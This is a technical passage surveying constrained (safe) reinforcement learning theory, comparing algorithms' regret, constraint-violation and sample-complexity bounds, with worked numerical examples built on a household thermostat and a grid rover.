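### Safe policies need more data than nearly safe ones

Results on a simpler task suggest that the loss of reward cannot be avoided. In this task, the program may break the cost limit while it learns, and only the policy it returns at the end matters. Under *relaxed feasibility*, that policy may fall short of the best reward by up to ε and exceed the cost limit by up to ε. Under *strict feasibility*, it may still fall short by up to ε but must not exceed the limit.

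Liu, Li and Yang (2026), in *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs*, give an algorithm that needs the following numbers of episodes, up to constants and logarithms:

relaxed: SAH³/ε², strict: SAH⁵/(ε²ζ²).

Here ζ is the largest margin by which any policy meets the limit, so it is at least the baseline's margin ξ. The relaxed figure matches the lower bound for problems without constraints. The strict figure is larger by a factor of H²/ζ², which is 144 for a 24-hour day (H = 24) with ζ = 2.

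The extra factor arises because the algorithm aims for a slightly lower limit to leave room for estimation errors. It lowers the limit by

Δ = ζε/(2H).

Mixing the best policy with the safest one shows that this lowers the reward by at most HΔ/ζ = ε/2. But the program must estimate the policy's cost to within about Δ instead of ε, which takes (ε/Δ)² = 4H²/ζ² times as much data. With ε = 0.5, the thermostat would need to estimate the expected daily discomfort to within about 0.02.

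The algorithm also removes the extra √S that remains in DOPE+. Without constraints, anchoring to the optimal value removes this factor, but the argument requires the optimal policy to be the best from every step onwards. This can fail under a limit on the whole day's cost, because the best policy for the day may not be the one that earns most from noon onwards. Liu, Li and Yang instead maximise reward minus λ times cost, where λ is a penalty per unit of cost. This replaces the explicit limit, so the program can again work backwards through the day. The algorithm raises λ when the estimated cost is too high and lowers it when the estimate is below the limit. λ is restricted to a finite grid, and the estimated model is updated only when the number of visits to some combination has doubled, so a union bound can cover all the cases.

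Strict feasibility is still a much weaker guarantee than zero violation. The algorithm uses optimistic cost estimates during learning, so individual policies may exceed the limit. The policy it returns picks at random from the policies it has run, and only their average cost has to meet the limit.

The strict figure matches a lower bound that Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári proved in 2022 for a related type of MDP. Liu, Li and Yang adapt this bound to the episodic setting. The 2022 bound holds even if the learner can query any state and action without first having to reach that state.

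The lower bound for strict feasibility also suggests a lower bound on regret. Suppose an algorithm never violated the constraint and had regret of C√K. Drawing one of its K policies at random would give a safe policy with an average shortfall of C/√K, so C²/ε² episodes would be enough to reach an average shortfall of ε under strict feasibility. By the lower bound, C must then be at least of order √(H⁵SA)/ζ. Every safe algorithm's regret would therefore have a factor of at least order 1/ζ in front of √K, and DOPE+ would be within a factor of √S of the best possible rate whenever its baseline has the largest possible margin. This argument is incomplete because a safe learner starts with a baseline policy, and the lower bound does not obviously allow for that knowledge.

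### Removing the baseline's margin from the leading term

In October 2026, Zuo and Stradi proved a lower bound for learners that do have a baseline. Its order is

√K/ζ + 1/(ξζ).

The first term follows from an example with one decision per day. Switching the heater off saves 1, while full heating saves 0 and keeps discomfort below the ceiling by a margin of ζ. With the heater off, discomfort is exactly at the ceiling in house 1 and 1/√K above it in house 2.

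A safe policy in house 2 must use full heating with probability about 1/(ζ√K). The two houses are so similar that the program cannot reliably tell them apart from K days of data, so it has to use full heating this often in both. Full heating is unnecessary in house 1, where it reduces the total reward over K days by about √K/ζ. With 10,000 days and ζ = 0.1, the program must use full heating on about 9 per cent of days and loses about 900 of the 10,000 it could have saved.

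Zuo and Stradi state their theorem for *adversarial* losses, which may change arbitrarily from one episode to the next. But the savings in this example are the same every day, and the argument needs only the costs to be uncertain, so it also applies to the problems that OptPess-LP and DOPE address. When the baseline is the safest policy available, ξ equals ζ, and no algorithm can reduce √K/ξ to √K. This answers Kitamura and colleagues' question for the worst case.

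The second term comes from starting with a small margin. Suppose two new schedules both save a lot of money, but one is safely below the ceiling and the other is above it, and there is not yet enough data to tell which is which. A policy that is safe in either case can use the two schedules on only about a fraction ξ/ζ of days. With ξ = 0.01 and ζ = 0.1, this is one day in ten. Telling the schedules apart requires about 1/ζ² = 100 observations, which takes about 1,000 days, or 1/(ξζ).

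The algorithm MA-OPS, from the same paper, can do better when some policy is much safer than the baseline. It first looks for a policy with a large margin, regardless of reward. In the house, this might be full heating all day. MA-OPS computes an optimistic estimate of the largest possible margin and a pessimistic estimate of a candidate policy's margin, and mixes the candidate with the old baseline so that every day remains safe. Once the pessimistic estimate is at least half the optimistic one, the candidate becomes the new baseline.

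The new baseline may earn much less than the old one, but the program uses it less often. Suppose the most profitable policy saves 8 a day and its pessimistic cost is 0.2 above the ceiling. The old timer saves 6 and has a margin of 0.1 below the ceiling, so the profitable policy can run on only a third of days, and the average loss is 1.33 a day. Full heating saves nothing but has a margin of 2, so with it as the baseline, the profitable policy can run on 91 per cent of days, and the average loss falls to 0.73.

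After the search, MA-OPS uses an algorithm called S-OPS, which Stradi and colleagues introduced in 2025. S-OPS picks its candidate with optimistic costs, so it never excludes the best policy and needs no enlarged reward bonus. It then uses pessimistic costs to decide how often to run the baseline instead. If e is the candidate's estimated excess over the ceiling and λ the baseline's share, the mixing rule for a single limit gives

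λξ = (1 − λ)e.

The right-hand side weights the excess by how often the candidate runs, which is when the program collects data about it. The counting argument therefore bounds the sum of this weighted excess by order √K, and the total use of the baseline by order √K/ξ. The original analysis counted the full excess every day, which led to 1/ξ² for margins below 1.

With S states at each of H steps, the regret of MA-OPS is at most of order

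(H³/ζ)S√(AK) + H⁵S³A/(ξζ).

The leading term for MA-OPS is smaller than that for DOPE+ when the safest policy's margin, ζ, is more than √H times the baseline's margin, ξ. For a 24-hour day (H = 24), that means about five times. If ξ = 0.1 and ζ = 2, the MA-OPS term is about a quarter of the DOPE+ term. If the baseline is already the safest policy, the MA-OPS term is larger by a factor of √H, because the variance argument in DOPE+ saves that factor and the analysis of MA-OPS does not.

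## What can be guaranteed when no safe policy is known at the start?

MA-OPS can replace a poor baseline with a safer one, but it still needs a baseline to run on the first day. Without one, no algorithm can guarantee zero violation. Suppose a program chooses between two heater settings once a day, and the limit on expected discomfort is 0.4. In house 1, the first setting causes no discomfort and the second causes 1. In house 2, the effects are reversed. If the program picks the first setting with probability p, the expected discomfort is 1 − p in house 1 and p in house 2. These add up to 1, so at least one is 0.5 or more, and every possible first policy breaks the limit in at least one house. The program has no data yet to determine which house it is in. Drawing the first policy at random does not help, because in one of the houses the draw is unsafe with probability at least one half.

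When no safe policy is known, a pessimistic check rejects every policy, because without data the upper bound on each policy's cost is at its maximum. OptPess-LP would then run its baseline policy, but here there is none. Xiong, Du and Huang (2023) draw the same conclusion in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* for a learner that starts with no knowledge of its environment. An algorithm can still limit the total violation if some safe policy exists.

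### Optimism about cost as well as reward

OptCMDP, the algorithm of Efroni and colleagues, uses optimistic estimates of both reward and cost, taking the upper bound on reward and the lower bound on cost. It runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose optimistic cost meets the limit. When the confidence bounds hold, the best safe policy satisfies this constraint, so the program doesn't need a baseline policy.

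The policy that runs in episode k has an optimistic cost of at most τ. Its true cost can exceed τ only by as much as the estimate is too low:

V_c(πᵏ) − τ ≤ V_c(πᵏ) − (optimistic cost of πᵏ).

The right-hand side shrinks as the program collects data, and by the counting argument, its sum over K episodes grows as √K. The total violation is of order H²S√(AK), the same order as the regret.

Slight violations contribute more to this total than blatant ones. Suppose a schedule exceeds the limit by g. The program can rule it out once the schedule's confidence interval is narrower than about g, which takes about 1/g² episodes, so the total excess is about 1/g. An excess of 0.2 lasts for about 25 episodes and adds up to 5, while an excess of 0.02 lasts for about 2,500 episodes and adds up to 50. Over K episodes, the worst case is an excess of about 1/√K, which is just too small to detect by the end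 and adds up to about √K.

### A price on discomfort

OptCMDP has to solve a large linear program every day. It takes less computation to replace the limit with an adjustable penalty on each unit of cost, like the λ that Liu, Li and Yang use, and then plan by working backwards through the day. In optimisation, such a penalty is called a *Lagrange multiplier*.

Liu and colleagues use this method in OptPess-PrimalDual, which they designed for an owner who knows that some policy has a cost of c⁰, below the ceiling τ, but does not know which policy it is. For example, the owner may have read that this type of heating system can keep daily discomfort at 3, when the ceiling is 4. The margin ξ = τ − c⁰ is then 1. The program starts with λ = 0 and does the following in episode k:

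1. It computes an optimistic reward, r̂ + (1 + HS)β, and an optimistic cost, ĉ − (1 + HS)β, for every state, action and step.
2. It works backwards to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward minus (λ/η_k) times optimistic cost, where η_k = ξH√k.
3. It changes λ to λ + Ĉ_k + ε_k − τ, or to zero if that is negative. Ĉ_k is the policy's total optimistic cost, cut off at zero.
4. It runs the policy for one episode and records what happened.

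So λ is a running total of estimated overspending, and λ/η_k is the price. The term ε_k is an extra margin, and because of it the program adjusts the price as if the ceiling were τ − ε_k. This margin is the only pessimistic part of the algorithm. It equals

ε_k = 5H²√(S³A) × (Z_k + 1) / √(k Z_k), with Z_k = log(16S²AHk/δ),

so it shrinks like 1/√k, apart from a logarithm.

### How the margins cancel the error

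The true costs exceed the ceiling by a total of

Σ (V_c(πᵏ) − τ) = Σ (V_c(πᵏ) − Ĉ_k) + Σ (Ĉ_k − τ).

The first sum on the right is the estimation error, which grows as √K, as it does for OptCMDP. The update of λ controls the second sum. Each update makes λ at least as large as its old value plus Ĉ_k + ε_k − τ. Adding up all K updates gives

Σ (Ĉ_k − τ) ≤ λ_{K+1} − Σ ε_k.

The margins therefore offset the estimation error, provided that λ stays small enough. It does, because a large λ makes the program favour low-cost policies. Some policy has a cost of only c⁰, so once ε_k is below ξ/2 and λ is well above H²√k, the chosen policy's estimated cost falls below the tightened limit and λ decreases again.

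For the small problem (5 states, 5 actions and 3 steps), the leading terms after 10,000 or more episodes are as follows, in units of H²√(KZ_K).

| Quantity | Effect on the total violation | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation errors | increases it | at most 200 |
| Final value of λ | increases it | less than 2 |
| Sum of the margins | reduces it | 250 |

The margins outweigh the other two, so the terms that grow as √K cancel, leaving a constant that does not depend on K.

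This constant is very large. Until ε_k falls below ξ/2, there may be no policy that meets the tightened ceiling, and the proof allows the largest possible violation in every episode. That period lasts on the order of H⁴S³A/ξ² episodes, up to logarithmic factors. With ξ = 0.5 and δ = 0.05 in the small problem, the formula for ε_k gives about 690 million episodes.

The program is likely to do much better than this in practice. After 10,000 episodes, ε_k is still about 54, far above the maximum cost of 3 per episode, so λ has risen quickly and the penalty is about 6,700 units of reward per unit of cost. With a penalty that large, the program runs the policy with the lowest estimated cost, so any violations result from poor estimates rather than the pursuit of reward.

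Tightening the ceiling by the margin ε_k also lowers the best achievable reward by at most Hε_k/ξ, and these losses add up to order (H³/ξ)√(S³AK). OptPess-LP has the same leading term, so allowing some violation does not improve this part of the regret bound. The benefit is that the program needs neither a baseline policy nor a linear program.

### When good days offset bad ones

The total in this proof counts days below the ceiling as negative, so they offset days above it. Efroni and colleagues distinguish two ways of measuring violation:

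net: max( 0, Σ (V_c(πᵏ) − τ) ),

excess-only: Σ max( 0, V_c(πᵏ) − τ ).

Suppose the ceiling is 1 and a program alternates between policies with costs of 1.5 and 0.5. Its net violation is zero after any even number of episodes, but its excess-only violation grows by 0.5 every two episodes and reaches 2,500 after 10,000 episodes.

Algorithms that adjust a penalty on discomfort tend to produce this pattern. In the earlier daily heater example, where the discomfort limit is 0.5, switching the heater off saves 1 and causes 0.6 of discomfort, while the low setting saves 0.2 and causes 0.2. The two settings are equally good when the penalty is 2 per unit of discomfort. The program always switches the heater off below that penalty and always uses the low setting above it. If it adds each day's excess to the penalty and subtracts each day's shortfall, it settles into a cycle of three days off and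 one day low. The three excesses of 0.1 cancel the one shortfall of 0.3, so the net violation stays close to zero while the excess-only violation grows by 0.3 every four days. The cycle's average matches the best policy, which switches the heater off with probability 0.75, but the program doesn't use that policy on any single day.

Efroni and colleagues proved excess-only bounds on constraint violation for OptCMDP. For their two Lagrangian algorithms they could prove only net bounds, in which episodes below the limit can offset violations in others. They believed this reflected a weakness of such methods and not just of the proof. They made the same distinction for regret, because a policy that breaks the limit may earn more reward than the best safe policy and so offset losses in other episodes.

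A net bound is enough for Liu, Li and Yang because their algorithm returns a policy drawn at random from those it has run. When the returned policy may exceed the limit by ε, they raise the limit slightly during learning so that the number of episodes does not depend on how safe the safest policy is. But later episodes cannot make up for some breaches. *Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) gives the example of automated anaesthesia, where a few severe breaches may cause a patient irreversible harm.

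### Margins that cover each episode

In OptPess-PrimalDual, a large margin in one episode can offset an error in another. Under an excess-only bound, errors cannot be offset this way, so the margin must be at least as large as the error in nearly every episode. FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo, Wang and He, achieves this with a margin that shrinks more slowly, as k^(−1/6) up to logarithmic factors.

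FlexDOME also has to stop the cycling between policies, so it adds a small reward for randomness (the entropy of the policy) and a penalty on large values of λ. The reward for randomness makes the policy change gradually with λ instead of jumping. In the heating example, if the weight on entropy is 0.1 and λ is about 1.73, the program switches the heater off with probability 0.75 every day, so it meets the limit every day without cycling.

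The exponent 1/6 comes from how quickly the algorithm can correct its errors. Let Φ_k measure the distance between the current policy and price and the solution of the modified problem. FlexDOME uses a step size of k^(−5/6) and a weight of k^(−1/6) on the two added terms. Their product is 1/k, and each episode shrinks Φ by a factor of about 1 − 1/k, so an error from episode j still has j/k of its effect in episode k. The estimation errors add up to order √k. Weighting each by its step size and by j/k gives

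Φ_k ≤ (1/k) × k^(1/6) × √k = k^(−1/3), up to constants and logarithms.

The error in a policy's cost is of order √Φ_k, or k^(−1/6). A margin that shrinks at the same rate, but with a larger constant, covers this error from some episode onwards. The excess-only violation is therefore constant up to logarithmic factors. But the margin also lowers the reward in episode k by order k^(−1/6), and these losses add up to order K^(5/6) over K episodes. For a million episodes, K^(5/6) is 100,000, compared with 1,000 for √K.

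The table compares excess-only bounds for algorithms that need no known safe policy, showing only how they grow with K.

| Algorithm | Regret | Violation | Guarantee for the final policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| OptCMDP (2020) | √K | √K | no |
| CPD-PO and OMDPD (2025) | √K | √K | no |
| UOpt-RPGPD (2024) | K^(6/7) | K^(6/7) | yes |
| FlexDOME (2026) | K^(5/6) | constant | yes |

Zuo, Wang and He tested FlexDOME on random problems with 20 states, 5 actions and 5 steps, in which reward and safety conflicted. Over five runs, its total violation stayed close to zero, while UOpt-RPGPD and a basic primal-dual algorithm oscillated and kept accumulating violations. With a fixed limit, FlexDOME had slightly higher regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Removing FlexDOME's two added terms brought the oscillations back. However, the researchers multiplied the margin by 10⁻⁵ because the theoretical value was too cautious,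 so the experiments support the algorithm's design more than the theorem.

Excess-only violation can stay constant with regret below K^(5/6) if the program first ignores reward and searches for the safest policy. Suppose the safest policy's cost is ζ below the ceiling. If the program applies ORLC to cost, each certificate bounds how far the current policy's cost exceeds the lowest possible cost. Once a certificate is narrower than ζ/2, the upper bound on the current policy's cost is at least ζ/2 below the ceiling. The program can then adopt that policy as a baseline and continue with an algorithm such as OptPess-LP, whose regret grows as √K. In the small problem with ζ = 0.5, ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound on wide certificates allows about 17,000 episodes of searching, and all violations occur in that period. Zuo, Wang and He credit Stradi and colleagues with achieving near-constant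 excess-only violation and √K net regret in 2025, though without a guarantee for the final policy.

### Guarantees for the final policy

When learning ends, the owner usually wants to keep a single policy. If the program in the heating example stops on a day when it switches the heater off, the owner keeps a policy that exceeds the limit from then on, even though the average over the cycle was safe. A *last-iterate* guarantee prevents this because it applies to the last policy, not just the average.

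Tran, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Last-Iterate Guarantees for Online Reinforcement Learning in Structured Constrained MDPs*, also use a penalty with added terms that damp oscillations. For tabular problems, their final policy earns within about ε of the best safe reward and violates the limit by at most about ε. The number of episodes this takes grows as ε⁻⁶, compared with ε⁻¹⁴ in the earlier analysis they improve on. With ε = 0.1, these terms are a million and 100 trillion, before other factors such as H¹⁶/ξ⁶, which is about 2.8 billion for three steps (H = 3) and a margin of ξ = 0.5.

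The earlier analysis let the upper limit on the Lagrange multipliers grow as 1/ε, which required the weight on the damping terms to be of order ε². Tran and colleagues improve on this by proving that a fixed limit is enough. The weight can then be of order ε, so the algorithm converges faster.

Zuo, Wang and He state a stronger result for FlexDOME with fixed settings, that after about ε⁻⁴ episodes the final policy is within order ε of the best reward and has no violation. Their error analysis does not seem to support this rate. With a step size of ε³, estimation errors that total about ε⁻² over those episodes leave Φ at order ε. The error in cost is then of order √ε, which a margin of order ε cannot cover. By the same calculation, reducing the cost error to order ε takes about ε⁻⁶ episodes, the rate that Tran and colleagues obtain.

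### Limits on every step

A limit on the expected total for a day allows a dangerous hour if the other hours are mild. *Step-wise* constraints instead limit the expected cost c of each step to at most τ, a number between 0 and 1. The violation is the sum of max(0, c − τ) over every step that the program takes, so mild hours cannot offset a bad one, whether on the same day or another.

Under such a rule, the program also has to avoid states that are harmless in themselves but can lead to unsafe ones. If the house is already very cold at 2 a.m., for example, even full heating may not keep the pipes from freezing. Xiong and colleagues find such states by working backwards. A state is *potentially unsafe* if every action in it has some chance of leading to an unsafe or potentially unsafe state at the next step.

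Their algorithm, SUCBVI, learns costs that depend only on the state. SVAE (Safe Variance-Adaptive Exploration), which Zuo, Stradi and colleagues introduced later, extends the method to costs that also depend on the action and the step. In each episode it works backwards and keeps an action as a candidate if it passes two tests:

- The lower bound on its cost, ĉ − √(2ι/n), is at most τ, where ι = log(32S²AHK/δ).
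- Every next state that the program has seen after this action still has at least one candidate action.

The program then picks the candidate with the highest optimistic reward. It is optimistic about safety because it treats every action as a candidate from the first day until the data show that the action is unsafe. On the good event, the program never discards a safe action.

In the small problem with 10,000 episodes and δ = 0.05, ι is about 21.6. If the limit is 0.5 and an action's average cost is 0.7, SVAE drops the action after about 1,080 visits, with a total excess over the limit of about 216. If the average cost is 0.6, SVAE drops it after about 4,320 visits, with a total excess of about 432. Halving the excess per visit doubles the total excess, as with OptCMDP.

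With high probability, SVAE's total violation is of order

H√(SAK) + S²AH²,

up to logarithms. The first term is the sum of the confidence radii over all visits. The second covers surprises, when an action leads to a next state that the program has never seen it lead to. There are at most S²AH surprises, and each can spoil at most the remaining H steps of an episode. If every action that breaks the limit exceeds it by at least Δ, the bound becomes SAH/Δ + S²AH², which grows only logarithmically with K. For costs that depend only on the state, Xiong and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a violation of lower order than √(SHK), and SUCBVI matches this rate for long runs.

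When a state has no candidate actions left, both algorithms ignore cost and choose the action with the highest optimistic reward. The bounds still hold, because the program reaches such a state only after a surprise. But a household would want the program to limit the damage at that point, and neither algorithm is designed to do that.

SVAE's regret is of order

√( SAH × min(V_Σ, K Var\*) ) + S√( AH³ × min(K, C) ) + S²AH².

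Var\* is the largest variance of an episode's total reward under any safe policy, and V_Σ is the sum of the variances the program encounters before its first unsafe action in each episode. A step-wise limit can make learning easier by ruling out actions with unpredictable results. If the total reward is completely predictable under every safe policy, Var\* is zero and the regret grows only logarithmically with K on a given problem.

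The quantity C measures how hard it is to recognise unsafe actions. An action that exceeds the limit by g adds 1/g² to C. An action that is harmless itself but can lead to a state with no safe actions adds that state's difficulty divided by the probability of reaching it. Suppose an action leads to frozen pipes once in 1,000 times, and all three actions available in that state exceed the limit by 0.5. Each of the three contributes 1/0.5² = 4, so the state's difficulty is 12 and the action that led there adds 12,000 to C. In the worst case C is larger than K, and the regret is of order S√(AH³K), which is √S times the best possible rate without constraints.

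Zero violation at every step again requires prior knowledge. Zuo, Stradi and colleagues cite a 2023 algorithm by Shi and colleagues that achieves it, but the learner must know which transitions are possible and start with a set of actions known to be safe.

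## Do the bounds still hold in large or continuous state spaces?

The tabular algorithms narrow their bounds by repeating the same action in the same state. A thermostat that sorts its readings into 20 states can do this. But a thermostat with ten sensors, each with 20 possible readings, has about 10 trillion states, and ten years of hourly decisions can visit at most 87,600 of them. Almost every visit count is then 0 or 1, so the intervals stay at full width and a pessimistic check rejects every policy, including the baseline. If the readings are continuous, a state may never repeat exactly.

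The program must therefore learn about new states from the ones it has seen, which requires an assumption about how the states are related. As before, δ does not cover the chance that the assumption is wrong.

### Linear models and the confidence ellipsoid

The simplest assumption is that values are linear in known features. Take one decision per day, and describe each heating plan by a list x of d numbers, a vector of length at most 1. The plan's expected comfort is x·θ, where θ is an unknown list of weights. The program estimates θ by least squares and summarises the plans it has run in the matrix

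Λ = I + Σ x xᵀ,

where the identity matrix I keeps the estimate stable when there is little data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true weights lie in the *confidence ellipsoid*

(θ − θ̂)ᵀ Λ (θ − θ̂) ≤ C², with C = B + R√(d ln((1 + k)/δ)),

after every number of days k. Here B is an upper limit on the length of θ, and R measures the noise. The ellipsoid is narrow in directions that the program has tried often and wide in the others. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the estimated comfort of any plan x is wrong by at most C times

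w(x) = √(xᵀ Λ⁻¹ x).

This width replaces 1/√n. If every plan has its own feature, we are back in the tabular case, and w(x) equals 1/√(n + 1) after n days on that plan.

When plans share features, the program also learns about plans it has never run. Suppose it has run a plan with features (1, 0) for 99 days and one with features (0, 1) for another 99. An untried plan with features (0.6, 0.8) then has a width of 0.1, the same as the two plans it has run. If the program had run the first plan for all 198 days, the untried plan's width would be 0.80.

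The *elliptical potential lemma* limits how often the program can meet a large width:

w₁² + w₂² + … + w_K² ≤ 2d ln(1 + K/d),

where w_k is the width of the plan on day k, just before the program runs it. The proof follows the determinant of Λ. Running a plan of width w multiplies the determinant by 1 + w², but after K days the determinant is at most (1 + K/d)^d. Since w² ≤ 2 ln(1 + w²) for widths up to 1, the squared widths can add up to no more than twice the logarithm of the determinant.

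By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, the widths themselves add up to at most √(2dK ln(1 + K/d)). With 10 features and 10,000 days, this bound is about 1,176, or 0.12 per day, regardless of the number of plans. The lemma plays the same role as the tabular counting argument, but its bound depends on the number of features instead of the number of table entries. Kitamura and colleagues take both the ellipsoid and the lemma from a 2011 paper by Abbasi-Yadkori, Pál and Szepesvári, and use them to build a safe algorithm.

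### When to run the baseline

Their one-step algorithm must keep expected utility above a floor b, and it has a baseline policy with a margin of ξ. A policy may choose among plans at random, so its width is the average width of its plans. Each day, the program does one of two things:

- If C times the baseline's width is more than ξ/2, it runs the baseline.
- Otherwise, it runs the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose pessimistic utility is at least b.

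The threshold of half the margin ensures that at least one policy, the baseline, always passes the check. A policy's pessimistic utility is below its true utility by at most twice the bonus, which under this threshold is at most ξ. The baseline's pessimistic utility is therefore at least (b + ξ) − ξ = b.

At the threshold, the baseline may have no margin for mixing in anything riskier. The mixture argument still works because the algorithm enlarges its reward bonus by a factor of 1 + 2B/ξ. The baseline's bonus is then at least B, the highest possible reward, so the baseline looks at least as good as the best policy.

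The elliptical potential lemma limits the number of baseline days, N. On each of them the squared width is more than ξ²/(4C²), and the squared widths add up to at most about 8d ln(2K/δ), including an allowance for the baseline's random choices. Therefore

N ≤ 32dC² ln(2K/δ) / ξ².

This grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, apart from the logarithm inside C. All the baseline days come at the start, because new data can only reduce a width.

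The constant is pessimistic. With five features, B = R = 1, a margin of 0.5, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 days, C is about 9.2 and the bound is about 705,000 days, roughly 70 times the length of the run. But if the baseline always uses one plan whose features have length 1, that plan's width after n days is 1/√(n + 1), and the plan passes the test after about 1,370 days.

The safety guarantee and the √K regret rate still hold, provided that utility and reward are linear in the features. For B = R = 1, the regret is of order √(d³K)/ξ + d²/ξ², up to logarithmic factors.

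### From one step to an episode

For a whole day of decisions, Kitamura and colleagues assume a *linear MDP*. Every state and action has a known list of d features φ(s, a), and the transition probabilities are

P_h(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a)·μ_h(s′),

where the program does not know μ_h. One way to picture this is that there are d basic kinds of hour, such as "heating up" or "losing heat through an open window". The features give the proportions in which each situation combines them, and the program has to learn what happens in each kind of hour. The paper treats rewards and utilities as known functions of the same features.

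Under this assumption, the average of any function of the next state is linear in φ. The program can therefore estimate the value of the remaining steps by least squares, without estimating a probability for each next state. Its bonus is a multiple of √(φᵀΛ⁻¹φ), with a separate matrix Λ for each step.

The program still computes its policy and its estimates from the same data, which added a factor of √S to the bonus in the tabular case. Here, the proof covers the possible value functions with a fine, finite grid and applies a union bound over the grid. The bonus multiplier is of order dH, compared with √d in the one-step problem, because the range of later values adds a factor of H and the grid adds a factor of √d.

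This only works if a small change in the estimates causes a small change in the policy. A policy that always takes the action with the highest score does not have this property, since a tiny change may reverse the order of two actions. The algorithm, OPSE-LCMDP, therefore uses a *softmax policy*, which picks action a with probability proportional to

exp( [ optimistic reward + extra bonus + λ × pessimistic utility ] / κ ).

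All three quantities include the episode's remaining steps. The extra bonus serves the same purpose as OptPess-LP's enlarged reward bonus. A small κ makes the policy nearly always choose the highest-scoring action, and λ sets the weight on safety.

#### Searching for λ

OptPess-LP's linear program would be too large here. OPSE-LCMDP only has to search for one number, λ. Before each episode, it tries a very large λ. If the resulting policy fails the pessimistic check, it runs the baseline. Otherwise, it tries λ = 0 and runs that policy if it passes. If λ = 0 fails, it repeatedly halves the range between a λ that fails and a λ that passes, then runs the policy at the passing end.

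In the earlier example, switching the heater off has a reward of 1 and a comfort of 0.4, while the low setting has a reward of 0.2 and a comfort of 0.8. We ignore the bonuses and set κ to 0.1 and the floor on comfort to 0.5. The search starts with a range from 0 to 4 and goes as follows.

| λ | Probability of "off" | Expected comfort | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 0.60 | passes |
| 1 | 98% | 0.41 | fails |
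| 1.5 | 88% | 0.45 | fails |
| 1.75 | 73% | 0.51 | passes |

If the search stopped here, the program would use λ = 1.75. Unlike the primal-dual algorithms, which adjust λ between episodes, OPSE-LCMDP finds a sufficient value before it runs any policy.

With exact values, a higher λ always makes the policy safer. With estimated values this can fail, but the search still ends with a λ that passes and a slightly smaller one that fails, which is enough for the proof. The two must be extremely close, because the estimated utility may change by as much as about (KH)^H times the change in λ. Each step halves the range, so the search needs on the order of H steps, up to logarithmic factors. For 24 hours and 10,000 days, narrowing the range by a factor of (KH)^H takes about 430 halvings. An earlier algorithm for linear CMDPs (Ghosh et al., 2024) needs on the order of K^H computations, or 10⁹⁶ for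 the same problem, and may also break the limit.

#### What the guarantee costs

With probability at least 1 − δ, OPSE-LCMDP never runs a policy that breaks the limit, and its regret is of order

(H⁴/ξ)√(d⁵K) + H²√(d³K) + d³H⁴/ξ²,

up to logarithms. The number of states does not appear. Kitamura and colleagues describe this as the first result for linear CMDPs that combines zero violation in every episode with regret that grows more slowly than K. The middle term is the regret of LSVI-UCB, a standard algorithm for linear MDPs without constraints. The safety check multiplies it by dH²/ξ, which is 5,760 for a 24-hour day with 10 features and a margin of 1. (The lower bound of Zuo and Stradi rules out removing the factor 1/ξ in the worst case.) The last term limits the time on the baseline, and in the same example it is about 330 million days.

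A tabular MDP is a linear MDP with one feature for each state-action pair, so the linear and tabular bounds can be compared. For the thermostat with 20 states and 3 actions, the number of features d is 60, and the leading term of the linear bound is about 95,000 times as large as that of DOPE+. Linear features therefore help only when there are far fewer features than state-action pairs.

In simulations, OPSE-LCMDP never broke the limit and its regret grew more slowly than K, while the algorithm of Ghosh and colleagues did break the limit. The method handles only one constraint, because several constraints would make λ a list of numbers, which can't be found by halving a range. The zero-violation guarantee also requires the features to describe the transitions exactly. If the features leave out a kind of hour that occurs in the house, the ellipsoid will shrink around a wrong estimate as more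 data comes in.

### Smooth functions and certified safe sets

Suitable features are often unknown, but similar inputs can still be expected to give similar results. A *Gaussian process* is a statistical model that uses this idea to give each input x an estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x), which together define an interval. It relies on a *kernel*, a function that specifies how closely the values at two inputs are related.

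Suppose the standard deviation is 1 before any data, and the program takes one measurement with a noise variance of 0.01. At the measured input, the standard deviation falls to 0.10. At an input whose value has a correlation of 0.9 with the measured one, it falls to 0.45, and at a correlation of 0.5 only to 0.87. With a suitable β, the confidence band μ(x) ± βσ(x) contains the true function everywhere with high probability, provided that the function is smooth in the sense the kernel defines and the program is given an upper limit on the function's complexity. The linear model is the special case where the kernel is the dot product of the two inputs' feature vectors.

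Sui and colleagues used such bands to expand their set of safe options. In an MDP, a safe state is useful only if the program can reach it safely and get out again. For example, a rover might find flat ground at the bottom of a crater whose walls are too steep to climb.

Murali, Deka and Baumann (2026), in *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning*, apply this idea to a grid of locations. The rover knows where each move leads, but not the reward r(s) or the safety value g(s) of a location, and it must keep g(s) at or above a threshold h at every step. It starts from a set of safe locations, and it knows a constant L such that g changes by at most L per unit of distance. Their algorithm, CoLSAFE-MDP, certifies a location s if three conditions hold:

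- Some certified location s′ has a lower bound of at least h + L × distance(s, s′).
- The rover can reach s in one step from the certified set.
- From s, it can return to the certified set through locations that meet the first condition.

The rover moves only within the certified set. It uses the upper bounds to find locations that might be safe, and of the certified locations next to these, it travels to the one with the greatest uncertainty. Once every interval in the certified set is within a chosen width, it switches to maximising an optimistic estimate of reward within the set. If all the intervals are correct, every location it visits is safe. This is a stronger guarantee than a limit on expected cost, but it requires known, deterministic movement.

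#### A cheaper band that never closes

Updating a Gaussian process takes time proportional to the cube of the number of measurements. Murali and colleagues replace the Gaussian process with a weighted average of the measurements within a distance λ of each location. A new measurement changes only a few stored sums, so an update takes the same time no matter how long the run is.

In the simplest version, the N nearby measurements have equal weight and the half-width of the interval is

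Lλ + (σ/N) √(1 + N) √( 2 ln( 2|S| √(1 + N) / δ ) ),

where σ measures the noise and |S| is the number of locations. The second term shrinks with more data, but the first does not, because the average includes locations up to λ away, where the true value may differ by Lλ. With the settings from the paper's 20 × 20 test grid (L = 0.08, λ = 1, σ = 0.04 and δ = 0.05), the half-width is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.12 after 25 and 0.10 after 100. It never falls below 0.08.

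In large or continuous state spaces, the safety guarantee still holds, but the algorithm is no longer guaranteed to converge to the best policy. If a reward t steps ahead is weighted by γᵗ, the proof's upper limit on the final policy's shortfall is at least 2 × 0.08/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this is 16, while the total discounted reward is at most 100 if each reward is at most 1.

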